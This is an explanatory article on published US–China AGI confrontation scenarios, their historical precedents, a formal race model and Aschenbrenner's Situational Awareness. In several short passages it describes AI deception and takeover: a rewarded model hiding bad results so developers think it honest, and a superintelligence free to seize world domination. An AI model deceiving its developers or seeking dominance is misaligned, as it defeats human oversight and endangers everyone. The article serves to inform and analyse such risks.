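# Published scenarios of US–China confrontation over AGI

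## What the scenarios are and the ideas they rest on

Since 2024, several widely read texts have described how the United States and China might come into conflict as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans, draws near. The worry behind these texts is that the first country to reach AGI might pull ahead so fast that its rival would rather steal, sabotage or fight than fall behind. Some are stories with dates, in which spies copy an American model and military forces move around Taiwan within weeks. Others argue for a policy and describe the crisis it is meant to prevent.

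Most of the discussion centres on four texts. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page series of essays by a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win a race to AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will hold each other back by threatening to wreck dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, tells a month-by-month story with two endings. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), whose release was reported on 9 July in Axios' *First look* (2026). Four of its six authors, as listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism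 Forum, also wrote *AI 2027*.

| Text | Authors and date | Form | What happens between the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Argumentative essays | China competes by building quickly and stealing secrets; Washington starts its own AGI programme to stay ahead |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025 | Strategy paper | Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that nears dominance |
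| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander, April 2025 | Dated story | China steals a leading American model, the United States retaliates, and the Americans then choose between racing and slowing down |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project (Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo), July 2026 | Plan in the form of a dated story | The two governments agree to slow down and inspect each other's datacenters |

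### Scenario, forecast and war game

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, often with a number attached, such as "There is a 30% chance that a Chinese company has the world's best AI model in 2029" (an invented figure). A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, and it may be worth writing even if nobody expects it to come true. According to *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an OTexts forecasting textbook, a forecast usually aims at a likely outcome, while each scenario in a set may have a low probability.

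Companies took up scenario planning through Royal Dutch Shell. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), Shell's planners thought that forecasts do reasonably well until the world changes in a major way, and then fail when errors do the most harm. So they prepared for a range of futures. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, takes the same approach to AI. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. *AI 2027*, by contrast, follows a single line of events that splits only near the end.

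A war game adds players to a scenario. In Perla's definition, quoted in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, the course of events "affects and is, in turn, affected by" the decisions of players on opposing sides. No author fixes the outcome beforehand, and according to the US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015), players often find that they must make decisions nobody anticipated. The French military's CICDE, in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2024), rules out prediction as a purpose. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises of this kind about AGI. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) described how participants face an acute national crisis while someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Rich Girven counted 52 two-hour sessions on nine crises, with over 1,400 player hours in all, or about thirteen people a session.

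*AI 2027* borrows from each of these. It draws on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. It also states a forecaster's goal, "predictive accuracy". Yet 2027 was only the team's modal year for AGI, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates with half the probability on either side, were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, with the rest later, has 2027 as the mode and 2030 as the median.

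The AI Futures Project calls *Plan A* a recommendation, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government follows its recommendations. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" in the scenario, while its rivals still have to behave believably. It would therefore count against the plan if China would never have signed, but not if Washington ignored it.

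### The basic concepts

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or another milestone will arrive. Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs already outplay people by that kind of margin, and a superintelligence would have the same lead in chemistry, hacking and military planning.

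AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, the rapid improvement that begins when AI does most of the research that improves AI. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of AGIs compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the process with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company does in one week the algorithmic research that would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips, which account for about half of current progress. It rises much more slowly than the AI workforce, because other bottlenecks remain and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. At one point in their scenario, 200,000 copies of a model do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders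 at thirty times human speed, but the multiplier reaches only 4.

A multiplier also lengthens a lead. If one company is three months ahead and works at a multiplier of 10, a rival without such AI would need thirty months to cover the same ground. This effect has limits. At a multiplier of 100, a training cost that used to halve every year would halve every 3.65 days, but Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that it would do so only five to ten times before research ran out of easy gains. Even so, a state that is months behind can see the gap as one of years.

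Progress also depends on compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, partly because of export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chinese firms in the story rely on smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips that are about three years behind. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, so anyone who copies them has the AI. In *AI 2027*, thieves steal the weights, a file of about three terabytes, in some 25 pieces in under two hours.

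Whoever has the AI may not be able to control it, because it may be misaligned, meaning it has goals other than those its developers intended. For example, a model rewarded for good results may learn to hide bad ones, and its developers may wrongly conclude that it is honest.

This matters to governments because it could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014. Bostrom's own definition was stronger, requiring a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". In his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one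 to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and his claim that such a lead would also defeat a nuclear arsenal relies on sensors, drone swarms and missile defences that nobody has built. The prospect of such a lead is also why he expects the US government to start the Project, an AGI programme like its atomic bomb programme of the 1940s, in 2027 or 2028.

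Fear of such a lead sets up a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look threatening to the other. Suppose China gathers its best chips at one guarded site and disconnects it from the internet to keep American hackers out. American analysts can no longer tell what goes on inside, so they plan for the worst and tighten secrecy at American labs, which Chinese analysts then can't see into either. This can get worse even if neither government wants a fight. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival keeps control of it.

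A government in that position may consider a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to stop an attack under way. Bombing a half-built datacenter would be an example. Sabotage is the wider term for damage to a rival's AI project, from covert cyberattacks, such as code that quietly spoils a training run, to physical strikes on datacenters. An escalation ladder is a list of hostile moves in order of increasing severity, for example spying, a hidden cyberattack, an open cyberattack and a missile strike.

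Hendrycks and colleagues combine these ideas into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and that the threat of sabotage deters such bids. A government that expects others to ruin its largest training run has less reason to start it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates MAIM's premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable one.

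The alternative to threats is an agreement. Parties that distrust each other need verification, a way for each to check that the other is complying, such as having an inspector count the chips in a datacenter. In *Plan A*, according to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments can locate 98.5% of existing chips, so the agreement has to work whatever someone does with the other 1.5%.

### Why a useful story can still be improbable

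A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening in full (0.8^10) if the steps are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance is 35% if each step is 90% likely, and 60% if each is 95% likely. Adding a detail may make a story more vivid, but it can't make the whole story more probable.

The steps of a real scenario are not independent, because many have a common cause. Aschenbrenner expects the same leaps in AI to wake up both Washington and Beijing, so if one has woken up, the other probably has too. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening in the fast world and 65% in the slow one, independently of the others within each world. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but all ten now happen together about 31% of the time, nearly three times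 as often as if they were fully independent. Almost all of that 31% comes from the fast world.

Dependence between steps can also make a scenario less likely than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. This would be true of a story that needed two thefts of model weights, since the first would lead the company to tighten security. The Chinese spies in *AI 2027* expect to succeed perhaps only once for this reason. A careful reader therefore estimates each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying those estimates gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent, so if each of them is 80%, the combined probability is still 11%.

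Scenario writers do not claim that their own stories are very likely. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives the writers' odds for *Plan A* or something like it as 5–20%. The broader danger can still be much more likely than any one story. If eight stories each have a 5% chance, no two of them can both come true, and all eight end in an attack on a datacenter, the chance of such an attack is at least 40%. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, and say that writing out the whole picture made them notice connections they had missed. Putting dates in a story also lets others check it later. Scenarios are most useful for showing readers what follows from a particular assumption.

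### Seven questions to ask of every scenario

Most of the disagreement between the texts comes down to how their authors answer seven questions.

1. How fast does AI improve once it does the research? If a decade of progress takes a decade, diplomats have time to meet and armies have time to adapt. If it takes a year, leaders decide on half-understood evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves think the pace of their 2027 could be off by a factor of about five either way.

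2. How much is a lead worth? A lead that brings only richer companies is no reason for war. One that could disarm a nuclear power might be. Safety depends on it too: Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead can pause to fix a misaligned system, while one two months ahead will not dare to.

3. How large is the gap, and does theft close it? Stolen weights bring a thief level in software overnight. They do not bring the chips to run many copies, so a state with a small share of compute may steal the best model and still fall behind.

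4. Who controls the projects? A chief executive cannot sign an arms treaty, and a president can promise a pause only if companies will obey it. Government control also changes how a datacenter looks from abroad, since a commercial site starts to resemble a military one.

5. Can each side see the other's progress? Satellites can find a building that uses as much power as a city, but they cannot show how capable the model inside is. A state that cannot see may strike at a project that was no threat, or miss one that was.

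6. Does sabotage work? The American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* do little damage because China has already sealed off its main site. MAIM needs attacks that do real harm, and it needs both governments to believe in them beforehand.

7. Is a checkable deal possible? Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break out and reach superintelligence before the other reacted. The authors of *Plan A* calculate that a secret project on the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to get that far. Much of the gap between those two views is a dispute about how much a small, hidden stock of chips can do.

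## Race stories written before 2024

Long before AI, people debated whether rivals could make a verifiable deal about a dangerous technology, or whether one should strike before the other grew too strong. Both options had serious supporters from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic weapons. Writers on AI later used this period as one of their main historical examples.

### The atomic monopoly and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

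Some wanted the United States to use its nuclear lead while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times favoured preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and so did John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells the fifth chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom* describes the proposal more loosely as "a nuclear strike, or the threat of one". A threat would have left the Soviet Union the option of giving in. Either way, the argument depended on timing, because American bombers could destroy the Soviet weapons programme without risking nuclear retaliation only until that programme produced a bomb.

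The other course was the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States would have handed its atomic capacity to an agency under the United Nations, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters, so that no country caught cheating could block its own punishment. According to Dialogue Review, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. A US–China agreement on AI would run into the same difficulty. Even if inspectors could count every chip, some body would have to rule that a country had cheated and then punish it, and neither government would trust a body in which the other had more allies.

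Bostrom asked why the United States passed up its chance to dominate the world, and whether a superintelligent AI would do the same. Governments have several reasons to hold back. They rarely risk everything for an even chance of doubling what they have. Their coalitions can split, since a faction within a winning 60% may turn on the rest. And bombing twenty Soviet cities would have killed an enormous number of people and perhaps lost the government public support at home. An AI acting as a single agent might have none of these worries. A state that owned a superintelligence would still fear losing everything or a split in its coalition, but fear of mass deaths would no longer hold it back if it could disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

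Readers disputed the atomic example as soon as the book came out. In the online reading group discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42. He guessed that losing a few cities would only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others would more likely seize its assets than submit to it. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability, especially a surprising one, could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

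Grace added that the United States might have dominated the world with the bomb because it was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found this much harder. Her point helps explain why governments have such large roles in the later stories, because a country that starts with a quarter of the world's economy needs a far smaller jump to dominate the world than a laboratory does.

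### De Garis and the closing window

Hugo de Garis, who built artificial neural networks in Japan and later in China, was writing about war over AI well before Bostrom's book. He set out the moral dilemma of brain-like machines in a 1989 essay, published as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human. De Garis's 2005 book *The Artilect War*, which he summarised in a paper of the same name, predicts that a war over whether to build artilects will kill billions of people late this century.

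The war in Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* is between two factions rather than two countries. Cosmists want to build artilects, which are superintelligent machines, and Terrans want to stop them because artilects may come to see humans as pests. The conflict begins with assassinations of company heads, and with arson and sabotage at robot factories. The Terrans know they will lose any war that starts after artilects exist, so they have to strike before then. The Cosmists can foresee this and arm themselves in advance. Russell's and von Neumann's argument had the same structure, as do later stories in which a state considers attacking a datacenter while it still can.

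The projected death toll is the weakest part of de Garis's argument. He takes the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50–100 million) and extends the curve to billions. Three wars provide little evidence for that projection, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also reports that audiences at his talks split roughly evenly when he asks whether humanity should build artilects, and he takes this as a sign of how bitter the conflict will be.

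De Garis mentions China in only one paragraph, as one reason why nobody will be able to stop the builders. He expected China to overtake the United States this century, and thought neither defence ministry could let the other get ahead in designing intelligent robot soldiers. The US–China race was therefore in the literature by 2008, although the war he described was not between the two countries.

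### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, left out war altogether. They asked how much safety competitors will give up merely to finish first. Their model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
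- µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point in a contest where skill can differ by ten.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and any disaster at 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster therefore hurts everyone equally. The model's solution is its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

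If two teams have enmity 1 and µ = 2, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.2 and 0.8, the outcome depends on what they know.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. It also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so both teams keep full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

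If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker 0.4. The stronger team wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team knows it leads by 0.4. If it kept its safety at 0.6, the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The weaker team would then have a nearly 20% chance of success, which is better than the zero it would get from losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster to 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

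Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the first row of this table. The other rows come from putting different numbers into the same formulas.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
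| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the second row, where enmity and µ are both low. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

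The rule for the leader's safety anticipates Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead buys time for safety. The result about information is easier to misuse as an argument against letting inspectors into datacenters. The teams in this model cannot make agreements, and they learn how strong a rival is but not whether it will keep a promise. The result therefore applies to a spy's report that the other side is two months behind, but not to an inspector's report that it has really stopped training. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, and warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

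The model also assumes that more safety always means less speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on this assumption in its case against racing, and cites the model among the works that argue for it. The trade-off would be weaker if some safety work also made AI more useful, for example by making it follow instructions better.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which racing countries deploy early however large the shared catastrophe might be. The intuition is that if the rival is going to deploy anyway, a country faces the disaster whether it deploys first or second, so the disaster doesn't affect its choice. The result depends on each country believing that its rival will deploy, and a credible agreement would change that belief.

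### How China became the named rival

The teams in the 2013 model have no nationality. Within a few years, public discussion was assigning nationalities to the competitors, partly because of two matches of the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China.

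Two months later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over a trillion yuan. A national plan takes longer than two months to write, so the defeat in Wuzhen can hardly have caused it. The dates gave American readers something definite to worry about. People still dispute whether the goals amount to a race for AGI.

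Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's operations in China, combined the match and the plan into one story in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. He expected China to catch up because he thought the big discoveries had already been made and success now depended on applying them. He argued that China had plenty of data, hard-driving entrepreneurs and a helpful government to do this. The 2024–2026 texts assume nearly the opposite, that the most important discoveries lie just ahead and that whoever makes them first may keep the lead for good. Lee also worried mainly about mass unemployment rather than war.

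Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, in 2018. Its final report, published in March 2021, warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and working with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The report dealt mainly with present and near-term AI in weapons, intelligence and industry. In 2025 Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which extended the discussion of US–China rivalry to superintelligence.

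Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already objected to the language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goals, but they treated the talk as a danger alongside the race itself. According to the abstract, the risks include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. The 2013 model suggests how talk alone could lead to less care over safety. A government that hears every day that losing to China would be a catastrophe will come to value a Chinese success at close to zero. In the model, this is high enmity, and the leader's safety falls as enmity rises. The abstract alone doesn't establish how large this effect is. Ó hÉigeartaigh later worked with others on how technology companies promoted the story, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley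 sold Washington an AI race* describes.

### A dated story from 2021

The most direct predecessor of *AI 2027* is a blog post by its lead author, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). *What 2026 looks like* tells the story of AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo posted it on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

The United States and China are in the background for most of the story. In 2024 they are in a "full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs, but this hardly slows hardware progress, partly because AI now helps design chips. That year the Chinese Communist Party, pleased with how AI propaganda and persuasion are working in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, privately brings forward its estimate of when it can safely annex Taiwan. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, one of them under the Party. Chinese chatbots express different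 politics from Western ones and are generally less advanced.

The chip battle was real, but it started earlier than the story predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists this among the story's mistakes, noting that Washington restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. Kokotajlo also expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. He told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that he had overestimated how fast companies could build them. He thought he had been basically wrong about propaganda too, though he was unsure how large its real effect was. The propaganda error weakens the Taiwan passage in particular, because the story attributes Beijing's confidence to propaganda.

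The technical predictions did much better. He foresaw that chatbots would become popular, that by 2025 developers would care more about letting models work longer than about making them bigger, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, and told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. He estimated that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5×10^25 operations. A reader of *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) suggested comparing this with Grok-2, a model trained in 2024 with about 3×10^25, and the grader agreed that this was the better comparison.

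That evaluation covered 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong. Five of the seven wrong predictions were for 2024, the last year covered, as one would expect if errors accumulate over time. The grader spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. He had the impression that the specific technical claims did better than those about society.

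This affects how much the record should count in favour of later stories about a confrontation. Predicting that text generators would become agents is a different skill from predicting what a president does after a theft of secrets, and the 2021 story gives little evidence of the second. The story also ends just before the AI takeover in Kokotajlo's unfinished draft for 2027. He later explained that he left that draft out because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, and that his median date for AGI was then around 2029.

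### What the later texts added

Most of these texts give no date soon enough to force a government to decide anything. De Garis put his war in the second half of the century. Bostrom thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century but was no more precise than that, and the 2013 model has no dates. Kokotajlo's story was the exception, placing the crisis only a few years ahead. Later texts did the same, so that the officials reading them might have to deal with the crisis themselves rather than leave it to their successors.

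The older texts also do not specify how much compute each country has. De Garis calculated that a hand-held artilect could perform 10^40 operations a second, against 10^16 for a human brain, but this is a physical limit for a hypothetical machine. Kokotajlo's story gives the size of a training run but does not divide the world's chips between countries. *AI 2027* gives China a definite share of those chips, so a reader can work out what a tighter export ban or a bombed datacenter would change.

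The theft of a finished AI is also missing. In the 2013 model a team's capability is fixed, so nobody can copy a rival's. In the 2021 story Chinese chatbots lag behind, and nobody steals a Western one. The atomic bomb is a misleading precedent for such theft. Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and it tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. A country that stole model weights would not have to rebuild the AI, so the victim has a reason to retaliate before the thief can use them.

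## Situational Awareness (2024): a government project to beat China

In the race that Aschenbrenner described in June 2024, China can steal a finished AI and the US government is the main actor. By AGI he means a system that could fully do his own or his friends' jobs, in particular the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His chapters give these dates:

| When | What he expects |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI outdoes people with PhDs at solving problems and earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year |
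| By mid-2026 | The key algorithms for AGI leak to China |
| 2026/27 | Officials in Washington become frightened |
| 2027 | AGI |
| 2027/28 | The US government runs an AGI project, the Project |
| 2028/29 | An intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | Superintelligence |

At some point in the last few years of this sequence, once an American victory looks certain, Washington offers China terms.

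### Counting up to AGI

*Situational Awareness* derives its date for AGI by "counting the OOMs". An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about three. The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, tracks effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their OOMs add.

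Training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and better algorithms added another 1 to 2. Aschenbrenner expects larger clusters of chips to add 2 to 3 OOMs and algorithms 1 to 3 in the four years to the end of 2027, for a total of 3 to 6. His best guess is 5, a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company could then train an equally capable model in about a minute.

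Aschenbrenner's best guess is somewhat generous. He thinks 2 extra orders of magnitude of compute are very likely, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but calls 3 only plausible because they would require a cluster costing $100 billion or more. Adding 2 from compute to his central guess of 2 from algorithms gives 4 orders of magnitude, or a 10,000-fold increase, which is a tenth of the headline figure.

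He also expects gains from what he calls unhobbling, such as letting a model use a computer or think for longer. In 2024 a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens (word fragments). He equates this with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with months. Based on experiments with the board game Hex, he suggests that these 4 orders of magnitude more thinking could improve a model as much as about 3 orders of magnitude more training.

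Aschenbrenner estimates how capable a model with five more orders of magnitude of effective compute would be by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so that another jump of the same size should produce an expert. The compute figures alone don't establish this, and he admits that such comparisons are flawed. He also names obstacles that could delay AGI past 2027. Developers are running out of internet text, and repeating the same text stops helping after about sixteen passes. "Unhobbling", his term for removing the limits that keep models from using their abilities, might stop at expert chatbots that can't work alone. He argues that companies will find substitutes, such as data that models generate themselves, because deep learning has got past every earlier supposed wall. That record is a reason to expect the trend to continue, but not to expect AGI in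 2027 in particular.

The same arithmetic leads Aschenbrenner to expect AGI either soon or much later. Nobody can spend much more than a trillion dollars on a cluster, so he expects each further order of magnitude of effective compute to take several times longer after the early 2030s.

### From AGI to superintelligence

AGI matters so much in the scenario because companies would use it for AI research. *Situational Awareness* estimates in its second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, while a leading company had a few hundred in 2024. It assumes that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, which is enough to fit ten years of algorithmic gains, at half an order of magnitude a year, into one.

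Aschenbrenner says the main limit on automated AI research is compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and automated researchers would have no more chips than their human predecessors. But he argues that they would waste fewer experiments on bugs and bad guesses, and says colleagues at AI companies told him this alone could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

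A second limit is the part of research that AI can't yet do. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 3.3 times faster (1 ÷ 0.3). A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 90% of the work. *Situational Awareness* therefore allows for a delay, with early automated researchers in 2026 or 2027 and the full speed-up by 2028.

Aschenbrenner credits James Bradbury with what he considers the most compelling objection to his prediction that automated researchers would greatly speed up AI progress. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. If extra researchers without extra chips achieve so little now, millions of automated ones might also achieve little.

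### How China catches up

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. He still expected China to become a serious rival once its leaders understood what AGI meant, and he saw three ways this could happen.

Aschenbrenner argued that China could make its own chips. It had shown that it could manufacture at 7 nanometres, the process used for Nvidia's A100. He estimated that an equivalent Nvidia chip gave two to three times the performance per dollar of Huawei's 910B, but he thought China could afford the difference. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips make up 50–60% of the cost of a datacentre. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12% of the total, so tripling its cost would make the datacentre at most a quarter more expensive. He conceded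 that it was an open question how many chips China could make.

*Situational Awareness* argues that China could also build faster than the United States. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

China could also steal American AI technology. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, *Situational Awareness* distinguishes between stealing model weights and stealing algorithmic secrets. Weights would matter most later, once a model could do AI research. A country that stole them then could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might move faster than the United States if it took fewer precautions. Algorithmic secrets already mattered. Aschenbrenner estimated that they could give American companies a lead equivalent to 10 to 100 times more compute,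 while export controls raised Chinese companies' compute costs perhaps threefold, so stealing the secrets could far outweigh the effect of the controls.

Aschenbrenner disagrees with people who say stolen methods are useless without the skills to apply them. He thinks Chinese engineers already have the general skills for large training runs, and that someone could explain the secret part of the recipe in a one-hour call.

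Aschenbrenner had some evidence that security was weak. Google DeepMind rated its own protection of weights at level 0, on a scale where level 3 would stop a state like North Korea and level 4 might stop the most capable states. US prosecutors had charged a Google employee who copied secret files into a notes app on his work laptop, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. But Aschenbrenner relied on his own impression of the industry for his claim that companies would leak the decisive breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

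### How Washington takes over

In the chapter *The Project*, *Situational Awareness* describes a US government that ignores AGI and then acts all at once. It bases this pattern on two cases. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still telling people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth over 10% of GDP. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

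*Situational Awareness* describes two events that could shock Washington into starting a government project. One is a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself or helps a novice make a biological weapon. The other is the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the American AI companies, which the essay presents as fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger.

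The government would not have to nationalise the AI companies to carry out the Project. They might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join.

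Aschenbrenner gives three reasons why companies can't handle superintelligence alone. A security expert told him that even after a private crash security programme, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the odds below 10%. He doesn't want a chief executive commanding what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. He also expects competing companies to race through the intelligence explosion unless somebody can order all of them to slow down. He is less sure that officials would do the job well, and expects them to act late and clumsily.

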